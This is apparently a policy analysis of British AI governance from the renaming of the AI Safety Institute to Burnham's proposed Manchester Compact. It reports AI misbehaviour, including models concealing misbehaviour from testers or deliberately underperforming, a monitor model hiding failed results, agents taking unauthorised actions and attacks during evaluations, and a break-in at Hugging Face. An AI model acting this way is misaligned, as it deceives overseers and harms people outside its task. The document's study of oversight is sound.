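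Britain's stated reason for not signing the Paris statement is consistent with its earlier campaign. Nine months before, in Seoul, ministers had named biological weapons and escape from human oversight as severe risks, and had planned to propose thresholds for such risks in time for Paris. The Paris statement contained nothing of the kind, so Britain, which had worked for those thresholds, had good reason to be disappointed. The Law Gazette concluded that Britain and the United States had declined to sign "apparently for contrary reasons". Britain seemed to find the text too weak, whereas Vice President JD Vance had warned in his Paris speech against too much regulation.

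However, there are several reasons to doubt this was the whole explanation. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The government did not say what wording it would have accepted. When a member of the House of Lords asked about the decision in July, Twycross (2025), a minister whose brief was gambling and heritage, repeated the spokesperson's February answer almost word for word. She added that Britain had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

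The national security complaint is also less clear than it sounds. The signatories limited the statement to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits" (Digital Watch, *AI Action Summit*, 2025). Britain could hardly object to the omission of military AI, since it had left the subject out at Bletchley Park. A more reasonable objection would have been that the statement did not address terrorists' misuse of commercial models, but Britain did not raise it.

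Downing Street's account of its dealings with Washington is hard to believe. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reports that American objections were already public on the Monday, when Kyle described the United States as an "unignorable force". On the Tuesday, the prime minister's spokesperson said the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position".

The strongest evidence against the official explanation is that the same government endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026, although it contained no more about catastrophic risk than the Paris statement. If weak language on security was reason enough to refuse in Paris, it should have been enough in New Delhi. One difference is that the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration but not the Paris statement. Britain may also have lowered its expectations of these summits by then, or been satisfied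 with the declaration's brief passage on the security of AI systems.

The law firm Pinsent Masons suggested at the time that the refusal was perhaps meant more as a signal to markets and trade partners than as a major shift in policy. That seems about right. Britain had an honest reason to be dissatisfied with the text, but it probably refused because it wanted to stay close to Washington. UKAI, a trade body for AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners". Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking organisation, thought the refusal put Britain's "hard-won credibility" on AI at risk.

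### How far the word "safety" disappeared

Kyle said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the new name brought AISI into line with what most people would expect such an institute to do. The government was less consistent about whether this was a change of policy. Its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, announced that national security and protecting citizens from crime "will become founding principles" of Britain's approach "from today". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) told Parliament that they "will continue to be a driving principle". His statement to Parliament is closer to the record, since DSIT had written in AISI's founding document that "both AI safety and security are in scope".

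Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, made the fullest case that the renaming was a retreat. She argued in Opinio Juris in November 2025 that Britain and the United States were erasing the language and expertise of AI safety. She compared versions of AISI's public pages and found that "societal impacts" had become "societal resilience", that references to "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare" had been removed, and that a phrase about keeping the public safe and secure had replaced "public accountability".

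These edits form a pattern, and the removal of phrases about inequality is good evidence that the institute changed more than its branding. The removal of "public accountability" is probably the most serious, since DSIT had originally justified AISI partly by the need for "publicly accountable evaluations". In Munich, Kyle said he had told AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, but that Britain could not discuss the results in public and would share them with its allies.

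Rachovitsa's claim that the vocabulary was disappearing "altogether" goes too far. In *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) still called itself the world's largest government team working on "AI safety and security research". Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists a partnership with Microsoft on "frontier AI safety" and a joint statement with Germany on "advanced AI safety and security", both from 2026. The government had already used the phrase "societal resilience" in its January 2025 response to the Action Plan, a month before the renaming and a week before Donald Trump returned to office.

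### Bias and other harms to society

When Britain renamed the institute, it also dropped a subject from its work. In 2023 DSIT had made "societal impacts" one of AISI's four testing priorities, alongside misuse, the strength of safeguards and loss of control. This covered privacy, psychological harm, manipulation, effects on democracy, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. DSIT also suggested that AISI might develop ways to look for bias in companies' training data. Before the renaming, AISI noted that the leading developers had agreed to work with governments on tests in areas that included societal impacts.

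In February 2025 the government announced that AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Birtwistle said it was unclear whether anyone else would deal with such risks. He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against AI. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, he accepted that a government has to protect national security but said it also needed to understand how AI affects inequality, jobs and the environment.

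Kyle (2025) answered this objection in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He said his department was addressing bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports new ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. This is a fair reply to the charge that the government had stopped caring about bias. But a grant programme is a poor substitute for testing a frontier model before its release, and AISI was the part of government with access to frontier models.

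Ministers probably cancelled a promise to work on bias more than a large existing programme. AISI's website lists about 25 posts from February 2024 until the renaming, and none mentions bias in its title or summary. This is a rough measure, since a general report on testing can include work on bias.

The reference to freedom of speech is odd, because DSIT had never asked AISI to work on it. The closest items in its 2023 plans were disinformation and the effects of AI on democracy, subjects that many American conservatives associate with censorship. Three days before Kyle's speech, Vance had said in Paris that nobody would turn American AI into "a tool for authoritarian censorship". An executive order that Rachovitsa cites also calls for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Kyle was therefore denying an accusation that came mainly from Washington, and his denial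 is better evidence of American influence than the new name is. The United States did not rename its own institute until June, so Britain cannot have copied the change, though it may have anticipated what the new administration wanted.

### AISI's work before and after

| Subject | Plans in 2023 | Plans and published work since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Priority | Priority |
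| Other crime | Mainly cybercrime | New team with the Home Office, covering fraud and child sexual abuse images |
| Loss of control | Priority | Priority, with more research on control and alignment |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Part of "societal impacts" | Separate research area, "human influence" |
| Effects on the economy and institutions | Democracy and trust in institutions | "Societal resilience", including jobs and critical infrastructure |
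| Privacy | Part of "societal impacts" | No separate research area |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of "societal impacts" | Outside AISI's focus |

The new criminal misuse team was the most visible addition. Its researchers built a large set of requests for help with crimes, such as how to hide embezzlement from a company's auditors, and tested a range of models on them. Another model graded each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial reply or substantial help. The team passes the results to developers so they can train their models to refuse more of these requests.

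AISI's research agenda lists six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dangerous uses of science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. The last three extend well beyond malicious attackers. Six months after the agenda was published, Rachovitsa wrote that AISI and its American counterpart "now focus only on security risks". She defined AI security as protecting AI systems from outside threats and malicious people, and safety as covering the full range of risks, intended or not. By those definitions, her claim was wrong about AISI when she made it.

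The plans for autonomous systems concern the risk that models escape human control. Researchers at the renamed institute wanted to study three ways in which a model might conceal bad behaviour from testers. It might misbehave so rarely that a small test would miss it, wait to misbehave until it had evidence that testing was over, or recognise the test and deliberately do badly. To map such dangers, the researchers adapted fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method from nuclear power and aviation that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

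Societal resilience was a new area of work for AISI in 2025, although Rachovitsa treated the phrase as an obscure replacement for something better. AISI planned to study people's overreliance on AI, instability in markets where many AI systems interact, and threats to the economy from changes in the labour market. Jobs, one of the subjects Birtwistle had described as missing, had therefore partly returned within three months. In February 2026 AISI published a pilot study of how much AI improves people's productivity at common tasks, carried out alongside the government's new Future of Work Unit. The new area's stated topics do not include inequality or the environment.

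A research agenda only states intent, so AISI's later output is a better test. Rachovitsa had worried that the agenda left little room for research on human influence. AISI labels one post from before the renaming as work on that subject, and four of the roughly 70 since. The four later posts cover voters' use of chatbots, persuasion, whether AI systems disclose that they are AI, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The share hardly changed and the numbers are too small to show growth, but the work continued. Sycophancy is a useful example because it can mislead people without anyone attacking the system.

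Work on loss of control at the AI Security Institute (AISI) grew after the renaming. Less than a month later, its *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* listed the possibility that developers would lose control of highly intelligent systems among the risks AISI was working on. AISI later published tests of self-replication, tools for supervising untrustworthy models, and a study of whether models would sabotage safety research. Its alignment fund, launched in July 2025 with over £15 million, had reached £27 million by February 2026, when AISI announced grants to 60 projects.

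Kyle's promise that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change" therefore held almost fully for the most severe risks but not for bias. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said its focus had been on security "from the start". That description fits its tests on cyberattacks and weapons but leaves out a quarter of its original testing priorities.

AISI also moved closer to the security services and the armed forces. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected that AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory signalled a turn towards using frontier AI in defence, where the models' weaknesses could endanger national security. The government described the partnership as a way to assess the risks of frontier AI, which is different from deploying it. The objection would be much stronger if the same people had to judge whether a model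 was safe and find military uses for it.

### Did Britain stop pressing other governments?

In his Munich speech, Kyle warned defence and foreign policy officials about the most extreme risk on the Bletchley agenda, losing control of advanced AI. He said this "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs", and cited the Report's warning that danger might come from the models themselves and not only from people who misuse them. Sunak had told people in 2023 not to lose sleep over the same possibility. Kyle's speech is hard to reconcile with the idea that Britain had stopped talking about catastrophic risk.

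Kyle's view of international cooperation had changed more than his view of the danger. Sunak had argued that a serious strategy had to include China, but Kyle said success depended on "the democratic world rallying together to maintain our leadership in AI". A government that mainly wants democracies to stay ahead has less reason to seek limits on AI that would bind democracies and China alike. Kyle also said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", and assured companies that AISI's testing was not "a barrier to market access".

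Technical cooperation continued throughout this period. AISI kept the secretariat of the Report, tested AI agents jointly with other institutes in July 2025, and became coordinator of the Network that December. In 2026 it made agreements with Germany and with Australia's new institute. These helped other governments test models, a norm Britain had promoted since Bletchley.

Ministers did much less to win new commitments from other governments. They had negotiated a statement in Seoul in May 2024, but Britain led no successor to it in 2025. In Paris, Britain withheld its signature without proposing anything better. It then joined the United States in trying to remove "safety" from the Network's name. The deal signed at Chequers committed the two governments to understanding advanced models better but set no shared limits on what companies could build. British ministers and leaders, then, let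 the campaign lapse for about a year and a half, until Burnham took it up again in September 2026.

Britain paused its campaign for international norms on frontier AI safety but did not reverse its position. It did not deny the risk or close the institute that studied it. But such a campaign depends on repeatedly asking other governments to act, and the ministers who could have asked were busy with data centres, investment and the relationship with Washington.

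### Whether "security" is a better word

The word "security" may persuade people whom "safety" would not. When William Hague campaigned against sexual violence in conflict, he presented the issue as a matter of national interest and security. Calling AI a security problem could similarly bring in defence ministries and intelligence agencies, which have money, staff and experience of planning for unlikely disasters.

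The word "security" also suited the Trump administration, which would not have been keen to sign a deal on AI safety but agreed to a partnership on "secure AI innovation". In July 2026 the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Even so, AISI lost some of its access to new models two months later, when the White House intervened.

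Other governments were less impressed, and the Network's members rejected the first attempt to rename it. Governments and scientists who had joined because of Bletchley thought "safety" described their work accurately, and changing the word to please one member looked political to them.

The change would have been harder to notice in China because, as Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out, Chinese uses a single word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security. The rest of Kyle's speech matters more there, because a Chinese official who reads that democracies must stay ahead in AI will probably take British "security" to mean security against China. Rivals can reach agreements on security, as the nuclear powers have done, but they usually share less information with each other than engineers trying to prevent accidents do.

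The Center for AI Policy also explains that the choice between the English words "safety" and "security" affects who has to act. People talk about safety when a thing might be faulty in itself, as with aircraft and nuclear plants, and about security when they fear an attack. If an aircraft fails a safety test, the manufacturer has to fix it before anyone may fly it. If a bank is vulnerable to thieves, people expect better locks and more police. A campaign framed around security therefore leads more naturally to cyber defences and work on crime than to the rule some participants at Bletchley had proposed, that a company must prove its model safe before release.

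Bias fits poorly under "security" because a lender's algorithm can discriminate without any attacker. AISI could easily drop ordinary accidents and unhealthy dependence on chatbots from its work for the same reason. It has kept some of these subjects by using "security" broadly. It describes loss of control as a security risk, which stretches the word's usual meaning but allowed research to continue when "safety" was unpopular in Washington.

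That broad usage now looks more reasonable than it did in 2025. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its own cyber tests. Its later investigation examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people will install. The targets faced a security problem, but no human had ordered the attack. The fault lay in the model's behaviour and AISI's supervision, and an engineer would call that a safety failure.

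## The 2027 G20 presidency and the proposed Manchester Compact

Britain has resumed promoting international norms on frontier AI, though so far mostly in words. In September 2026 Andy Burnham told the United Nations that he would use Britain's G20 presidency to seek global principles for frontier AI. By the end of November he had four principles and a name for the proposed agreement, the Manchester Compact. He is asking for more than Sunak did at Bletchley Park, and his audience is less willing, because the G20 decides by consensus and Britain did not choose its members.

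### The "honest broker"

Burnham was already under pressure to act on AI when he spoke at the UN. After researchers at Anthropic warned that AI could kill everyone, Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to the prime minister, called for a treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reported that Jones wrote to Burnham and to the heads of the UN and the OECD. King Charles convened a meeting on AI the week before the speech, and Burnham presented his G20 announcement as following from it.

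In his speech on 22 September, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker". *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Politico report for the phrase. He argued that elected governments should make the fundamental decisions about AI. His model was the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, in which small working groups drew up principles that each country then implemented at home (ABC Color, *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"*, 2026). He wanted similar principles and standards for AI to give governments the transparency and access they need to prepare for its risks.

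The method suits AI because countries with very different laws could apply the same principle in their own way, but the politics are less encouraging. When Britain last hosted the G20, in 2009, leaders pledged an additional $1.1 trillion for the world economy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit*. By then, every government could see the crisis in its own accounts and wanted it to end. Governments still disagree about whether AI is heading for a crisis, and the United States may think it has more to gain from staying ahead.

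It is also hard to see Britain as a neutral broker between the United States and China. On the day of the speech, Burnham announced a partnership with the American Department of War on AI and autonomy, which he said would help to "deter those who threaten our security" (The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*). Chinese officials would have good reason to treat Britain as part of the American side, although a country can have allies and still mediate. When The Economist asked Burnham in November whether Britain could bring the two powers together on supervising AI, he said, "As I sit here today, that feels challenging", but he thought Britain had to aim for it anyway (Hornung's *Burnham*, for the news agency UPI).

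Burnham's tone became more urgent at the end of November. On Friday 27 November a cyberattack hit the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which took services offline. On Saturday Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. AISI's letter reached him on Sunday, and on Monday he read parts of it to the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair the other parliamentary committees.

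### AISI's letter

AISI's directors signed the letter, which the institute published as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Their starting point was that companies already use AI to build their next models. Faisal's *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (2026) reports the figures they cited. Anthropic said that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. No outsider has audited either figure, and OpenAI's measures how heavily the company used its agents, not how much they discovered.

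On safety, the directors wrote that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes them as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

The two points are more worrying together. If AI does more of the research, development could speed up, leaving people less time to assess each model. People would also see less of the work and depend more on AI systems to check other AI systems.

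AISI had tested how well one model did such checking. According to Faisal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Perhaps the written reasoning made bad behaviour look justified, in which case a developer could weaken supervision by letting the supervisor read that reasoning. The model also hid failed results from reviewers, and in 85% of runs it suspected that somebody was examining it, so its behaviour in ordinary use could be worse than in these tests.

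AISI said it was "highly uncertain" how far the automation of research would go, including whether AI could ever build more capable AI without people (recursive self-improvement). It was also "highly uncertain" about its conclusion that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them. It did not hedge its statement about methods for controlling AI. Someone who rejects the idea of recursive self-improvement would therefore still have to explain why it is safe to give more and more work to systems that nobody can reliably control.

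### From a letter to a prime minister's argument

Burnham read AISI's doubts aloud along with its warnings, and published the letter the same afternoon. He then went further in his own words. The Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) shows that Burnham himself said the prospect of recursive self-improvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", a remark the Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed to AISI. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reported that he also told the MPs "we're at the tipping point". That is a much stronger claim than AISI's, which was that something "could" happen and that experts are highly uncertain.

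The cyberattack is evidence of a different danger from the one in the warning, although it made the warning feel immediate. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. If so, the AI presumably did what the attackers wanted, whereas AISI's main worry was AI that does not do what anyone wants. Burnham also said that the National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. A rise that steep probably reflects some real increase in attacks, but organisations also report more of what they have learned to look for.

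Still, Burnham could draw on a public body that had tested the models itself, which is roughly what AISI's founders had hoped for. He credited Sunak with establishing it and called it a "global asset". He also admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, but said he was now "extremely relieved" that he had, and that Kanishka Narayan had greatly improved his colleagues' understanding of AI. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and wrote to the Liaison Committee about AI the same day (Burnham (2026), *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*).

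AISI's closeness to the prime minister helps it get attention at home but could make it less persuasive abroad. It is part of the government it advises, and its letter arrived the day before a hearing at which he planned to say "something significant" about AI. There is no sign that he shaped its conclusions. But AISI identified the problem, will draft standards for it, and is offering to help other countries with the testing. A sceptical government might reasonably want a second opinion, and the UN's scientific panel, which has also written about loss of control, is probably the best source.

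### What the four principles would require

Burnham gave each principle only a sentence or two. This table lists the duties that states and developers would probably have to accept if they took the principles seriously.

| Principle | Governments | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Have the power to make a developer stop or change a system | Keep people able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, including when it is building another model |
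| Transparency | Define an incident, receive the reports and warn other governments | Disclose known risks and report incidents quickly |
| Independent verification | Find qualified experts and let them into the country's own companies | Give these experts access, possibly by having them work inside the laboratory |
| AI for good | Decide who counts as a "bad actor" | Limit who can use the most capable models, and build them for uses such as science and medicine |

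Control is the hardest of the four principles to meet. Burnham words it as "AI does what we want", but his own institute had just told him that nobody knows how to ensure this. Read literally, the principle would rule out every frontier model now in use. Governments will surely read it more loosely, as a duty to watch for failures and keep the means to intervene. They could give it some force by requiring, for example, that a named person approve each step when AI trains a new model. Burnham has not said what he would require.

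Transparency would be easier to turn into a rule. Britain's own Cyber Security and Resilience Bill already takes a similar approach. It will require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with fines for those that break the rules. A compact would need an equivalent deadline and an agreed list of what to report. Without them, each company would decide for itself whether an agent that escaped from a test was an incident or a bug. A developer can also be transparent with its evaluator but keep the findings from the public. Byrne, the MP who chairs the business and trade committee, said at the hearing that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

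The difficult question about verification is whose experts would do it. If companies chose and paid their own auditors, other governments would have little reason to trust the results. If the experts came from abroad, the United States would have to let foreigners examine its most valuable companies, and in September it was unwilling to let even AISI see some new models first. China would face the same choice over its own developers. The most realistic option may be for each country to check its own companies using a shared method and publish enough for others to judge the work. The Network of institutes has already agreed on some of the methods.

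The "AI for good" principle could cause the most trouble in the G20, whose members include India, Brazil, South Africa and Indonesia, even though it looks the most harmless. The version Downing Street published mostly expresses a hope that the public can be confident in the technology. At the hearing, however, Burnham said developers should focus on how to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors", which would be very hard to reconcile with releasing powerful models openly. China asked for open-source access at Bletchley Park, and India made access the theme of its own summit. Countries that cannot build a frontier model have the most to lose if a few governments and companies decide who deserves one.

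### Compared with Bletchley

At Bletchley Park in 2023, governments described loss of control as a possible harm. Burnham wants them to accept human control as a requirement, which would be a much bigger commitment. Prompt reporting of incidents and experts working inside laboratories would also be new, because the Bletchley Declaration only encouraged developers to be open about their plans. Some of these ideas came up in the 2023 discussions, but Britain did not adopt them then.

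In other respects the four principles are vaguer. They do not single out any danger, whereas the Declaration's signatories expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. "AI for good" adds little to the Declaration's aim that AI should be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", as quoted in Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park*. The principles also fall short of the companies' commitments in Seoul, since Burnham has proposed neither a risk threshold nor a duty to stop when a model exceeds it.

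Amodei, the head of one leading AI company, has asked for more than Prime Minister Burnham has. In November, Amodei published principles for AI legislation that included risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to International Business Times UK. Burnham's list is much the same but omits the pace of development. A limit on speed would be the hardest measure to get Washington and Beijing to accept, so Burnham may have left it out for tactical reasons. But AISI's argument is largely about speed, and better reporting would not by itself give anyone more time.

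Everything in the proposal is still voluntary. Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and responsible, and his government plans to seek international agreement before legislating at home (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)). Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, objected in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that laboratories were unlikely to open up voluntarily, and suggested making transparency a condition of operating in Britain. Burnham told the committee that some people in the laboratories, worried by the acceleration, had said that intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but it is easy for a company to welcome principles that are not yet rules. Companies also supported the Seoul commitments, and several then missed the deadline for publishing even a framework.

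### The road to Manchester

10 Downing Street promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders' summit in Miami, which Faisal dates to 14 and 15 December. That left AISI about two weeks. At best, the standards will give other governments something specific to discuss when the United States hands the presidency to Britain. British ministers and officials would then have most of 2027 to negotiate before leaders meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November.

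A year is a short time to negotiate an international agreement, but AI capabilities can change a lot in that time. If the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated in February still held, models would be able to complete cyber tasks more than five times as long by the Manchester summit as they could at the Miami summit. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act. This is a good reason to agree on incident reporting early in the year and leave the harder questions about control to the leaders.

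### The G20 as a forum

In principle, the G20 is a much better forum than an invitation-only summit. Its members are 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union, which together account for 85% of the world's economic output and two-thirds of its population, according to the Cabinet Office. The two critical states, the United States and China, are both members, so Burnham does not have to argue with his own party about whether to invite China, as Sunak did. The African Union can represent a continent that had only three governments at Bletchley Park. The presidency also gives Britain a year of ministerial meetings rather than a two-day summit.

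Sunak, however, chose his guests and settled the text before they arrived. Any G20 member, including Russia, can block a joint text. Burnham has said that British sanctions would keep Vladimir Putin out of the country, and Hornung reports that organisers of a G20 event in Atlanta in October cancelled the group photograph because European diplomats refused to stand beside the Russian foreign minister. A dispute about Ukraine could therefore block an AI agreement even if no member objects to its contents.

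The G20's record on AI shows that consensus tends to produce commitments that are easy to keep. *Digital Economy* (2024), by the G20 Research Group, dates the G20's work on AI to the principles that leaders endorsed in Osaka in 2019. In New Delhi in 2023, leaders promised to "promote international cooperation and further discussions" on governing AI. The group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) gave every member it assessed, including the United States, China and Russia, a perfect score for keeping that promise. If the Manchester Compact earns the same score, it will probably be because it requires as little as the promise to hold more discussions did.

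Under the American presidency, the G20 moved away from what Burnham wants. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* describes the Carolina Principles, which ministers announced alongside an "AI Prosperity Compact" on training and public-private partnerships. Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser, argued against treating each new technology as a "first-of-its-kind policy problem". Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the meeting to regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone. Huang's distinction is sensible for many technologies, but it works badly for harms that people might be unable to reverse once they occur.

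President Trump has been blunter than his officials. His September post about needing only a smart president left little room for international rules, and the Associated Press contrasted it with Burnham's warning. Burnham nevertheless tactfully borrowed the president's word, telling MPs that the four principles should start a conversation about "global guardrails". There is some common ground. The principles do not require a new regulator, so a government could accept them without contradicting the Carolina Principles, and American agencies already examine frontier models before release. Washington would probably object to foreigners examining the models, or to an agreement that slows American companies but not Chinese ones.

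China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which contained hardly any obligations, but stayed out of the agreement on testing the next day. The Compact would require much more of China, including outside checks on its developers and limits on models that Chinese companies now give away. Burnham told The Economist that he wants to work with Xi Jinping. He may find it easier to get Chinese support for incident reporting, which would also warn Beijing about failures in American models, than for restricting powerful models to "good actors" chosen in the West.

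The proposal has been received more warmly in the UK. Byrne told Burnham that the principles were "really good to hear" and echoed a report his committee had published two weeks earlier. Smout and Piper report in *UK PM Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had called the week before for more international cooperation on testing new models. Burnham also mentioned a further session at the palace to follow up work at Ditchley Park, a conference centre in Oxfordshire. The King can bring together people who might decline a minister's invitation, but he cannot negotiate for the government.

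Britain will probably have to choose between a weak text that every G20 member accepts and a stronger one that only some of them sign. Seoul is a precedent for the stronger text. After China stayed out, the ministers there agreed on more specific language than at Bletchley. A stronger text without China would be worth having if the United States signed it, since most of the leading developers are American. If neither country signed, the text would mainly bind countries that have no frontier models to control.

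## Whether Britain has the means to lead

Britain plans to ask the G20 to keep advanced AI under human control, but no British law allows anyone to inspect a frontier model before its release or to stop a company from releasing it. Nearly all the companies concerned are American or Chinese. A minister in Delhi or Brasília could reasonably ask why other countries should accept rules that Britain has not adopted itself, when it makes few of the models they would cover.

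In 2023 Britain hardly needed legislation to lead, because it could already do what it was asking of other governments: take catastrophic risk seriously, test models and share an account of the science. AISI probably did more to promote testing than any statute would have. The Manchester Compact is harder to promote by example alone, because human control means little unless someone has the power to make a company stop.

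### The missing law

Sunak's government decided in March 2023 not to create an AI regulator or AI legislation. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, the government wanted to stay flexible and encourage innovation. In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, it accepted that every country would eventually need laws on AI, once people understood the risks better, but it set no date.

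Labour's 2024 manifesto went further, promising "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). The King's Speech that July, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, repeated the aim in softer words but included no AI bill. In November Peter Kyle told a Financial Times conference that legislation would come the following year. The Guardian reported that ministers delayed the bill in February 2025 to stay in line with the Trump administration, and again in June, when they decided on a broader bill that would also cover copyright and take at least another year.

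By May 2026 the government had stopped mentioning the promise in its answers. When an MP asked how ministers were making sure that companies developed AI responsibly, Kanishka Narayan named AISI, a growing industry of firms that check AI systems, and "robust regulation at the point of use" (Westminster Brief). Regulation at the point of use was already Sunak's policy in the white paper, and it does not cover the company that trains a model.

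There were some good reasons to wait. A law drafted in 2024 with chatbots in mind might have missed agents that break into other companies' systems. But Parliament could have given AISI a right to see models through a short act that did not describe the technology in detail. In January 2025 the government said it intended to put the institute on a legal footing, and nearly two years later it had not done so.

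Burnham is waiting to legislate because he wants an international agreement first. If Britain alone had strict rules, a company could launch its models elsewhere, and a common standard would remove that temptation. But G20 leaders do not meet in Manchester until November 2027, and if Britain waited for them, a law would be unlikely before 2028. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, so Labour could easily reach the end of the parliament without having kept its promise.

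### What the parliamentary committees want

Two committees called for legislation in the autumn of 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers from several parties, reported in September. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, the committee wants a single independent body to oversee AI, with the power to impose sanctions. It also wants stricter duties for riskier systems and a ban on some uses, such as subliminal techniques. Because the committee's subject was human rights, its bill would cover many of the present harms that Sunak left off the agenda at Bletchley Park.

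In November Liam Byrne's business committee published *Guardrails for Growth*, which focuses more on the most powerful models. Developers told the committee they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each used its own safety thresholds and judged for itself whether it had met them. Former employees described commercial pressures and contracts that discouraged staff from speaking up. The committee listed ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, according to the technology law society SCL, and called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament.

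Several of the ten weaknesses correspond closely to the principles that Burnham has proposed to other countries.

| Burnham's principle | Position in Britain, early December 2026 | What the committee wants |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nobody can order a developer to stop | A regulator able to pause high-risk training and testing, block deployment and suspend services |
| Transparency | No general duty on developers to report AI incidents | Mandatory reports of incidents and near misses, and protection for whistleblowers |
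| Independent verification | Companies choose whether to give AISI access | Legal powers to see models and require independent checks |
| AI for good | Ordinary criminal law, with no special rules on releasing powerful models | Stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, and suitable offences for misuse |

The committee also found that Britain has no legal definition of an unacceptable harm, weak controls on how companies train and contain their models, and inadequate routes to compensation. It wants safeguards to apply during development as well as after release. The July break-in at Hugging Face supports the committee's position, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during an evaluation.

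The new regulator would be separate from AISI. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. A company could then challenge the evidence before a body that had not produced it. The arrangement might also help AISI keep the companies' trust, since the testers would have no power to punish anyone. But the companies would probably become more guarded, knowing that a bad result could lead the regulator to block a model.

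The LabourList article proposes making AISI the regulator because it already has the expertise. That would be quicker than setting up a second body, which would have to compete with AISI for the same few researchers. The committee's plan for a separate regulator still seems better, provided the regulator could rely on AISI's tests instead of repeating them. A body that did both the testing and the regulating would be under pressure to produce findings that justified its last decision.

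The committee asked ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency within three months, including an assessment of whether a treaty was possible. It also warned that the search for international agreement must not delay safeguards at home.

### The measures of October 2026

On 12 October Narayan announced several new initiatives (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*), but none has yet changed the law. In the government's press release, ministers promised only to "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and to consider how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. The bill was still in the House of Lords, according to Woollacott (2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

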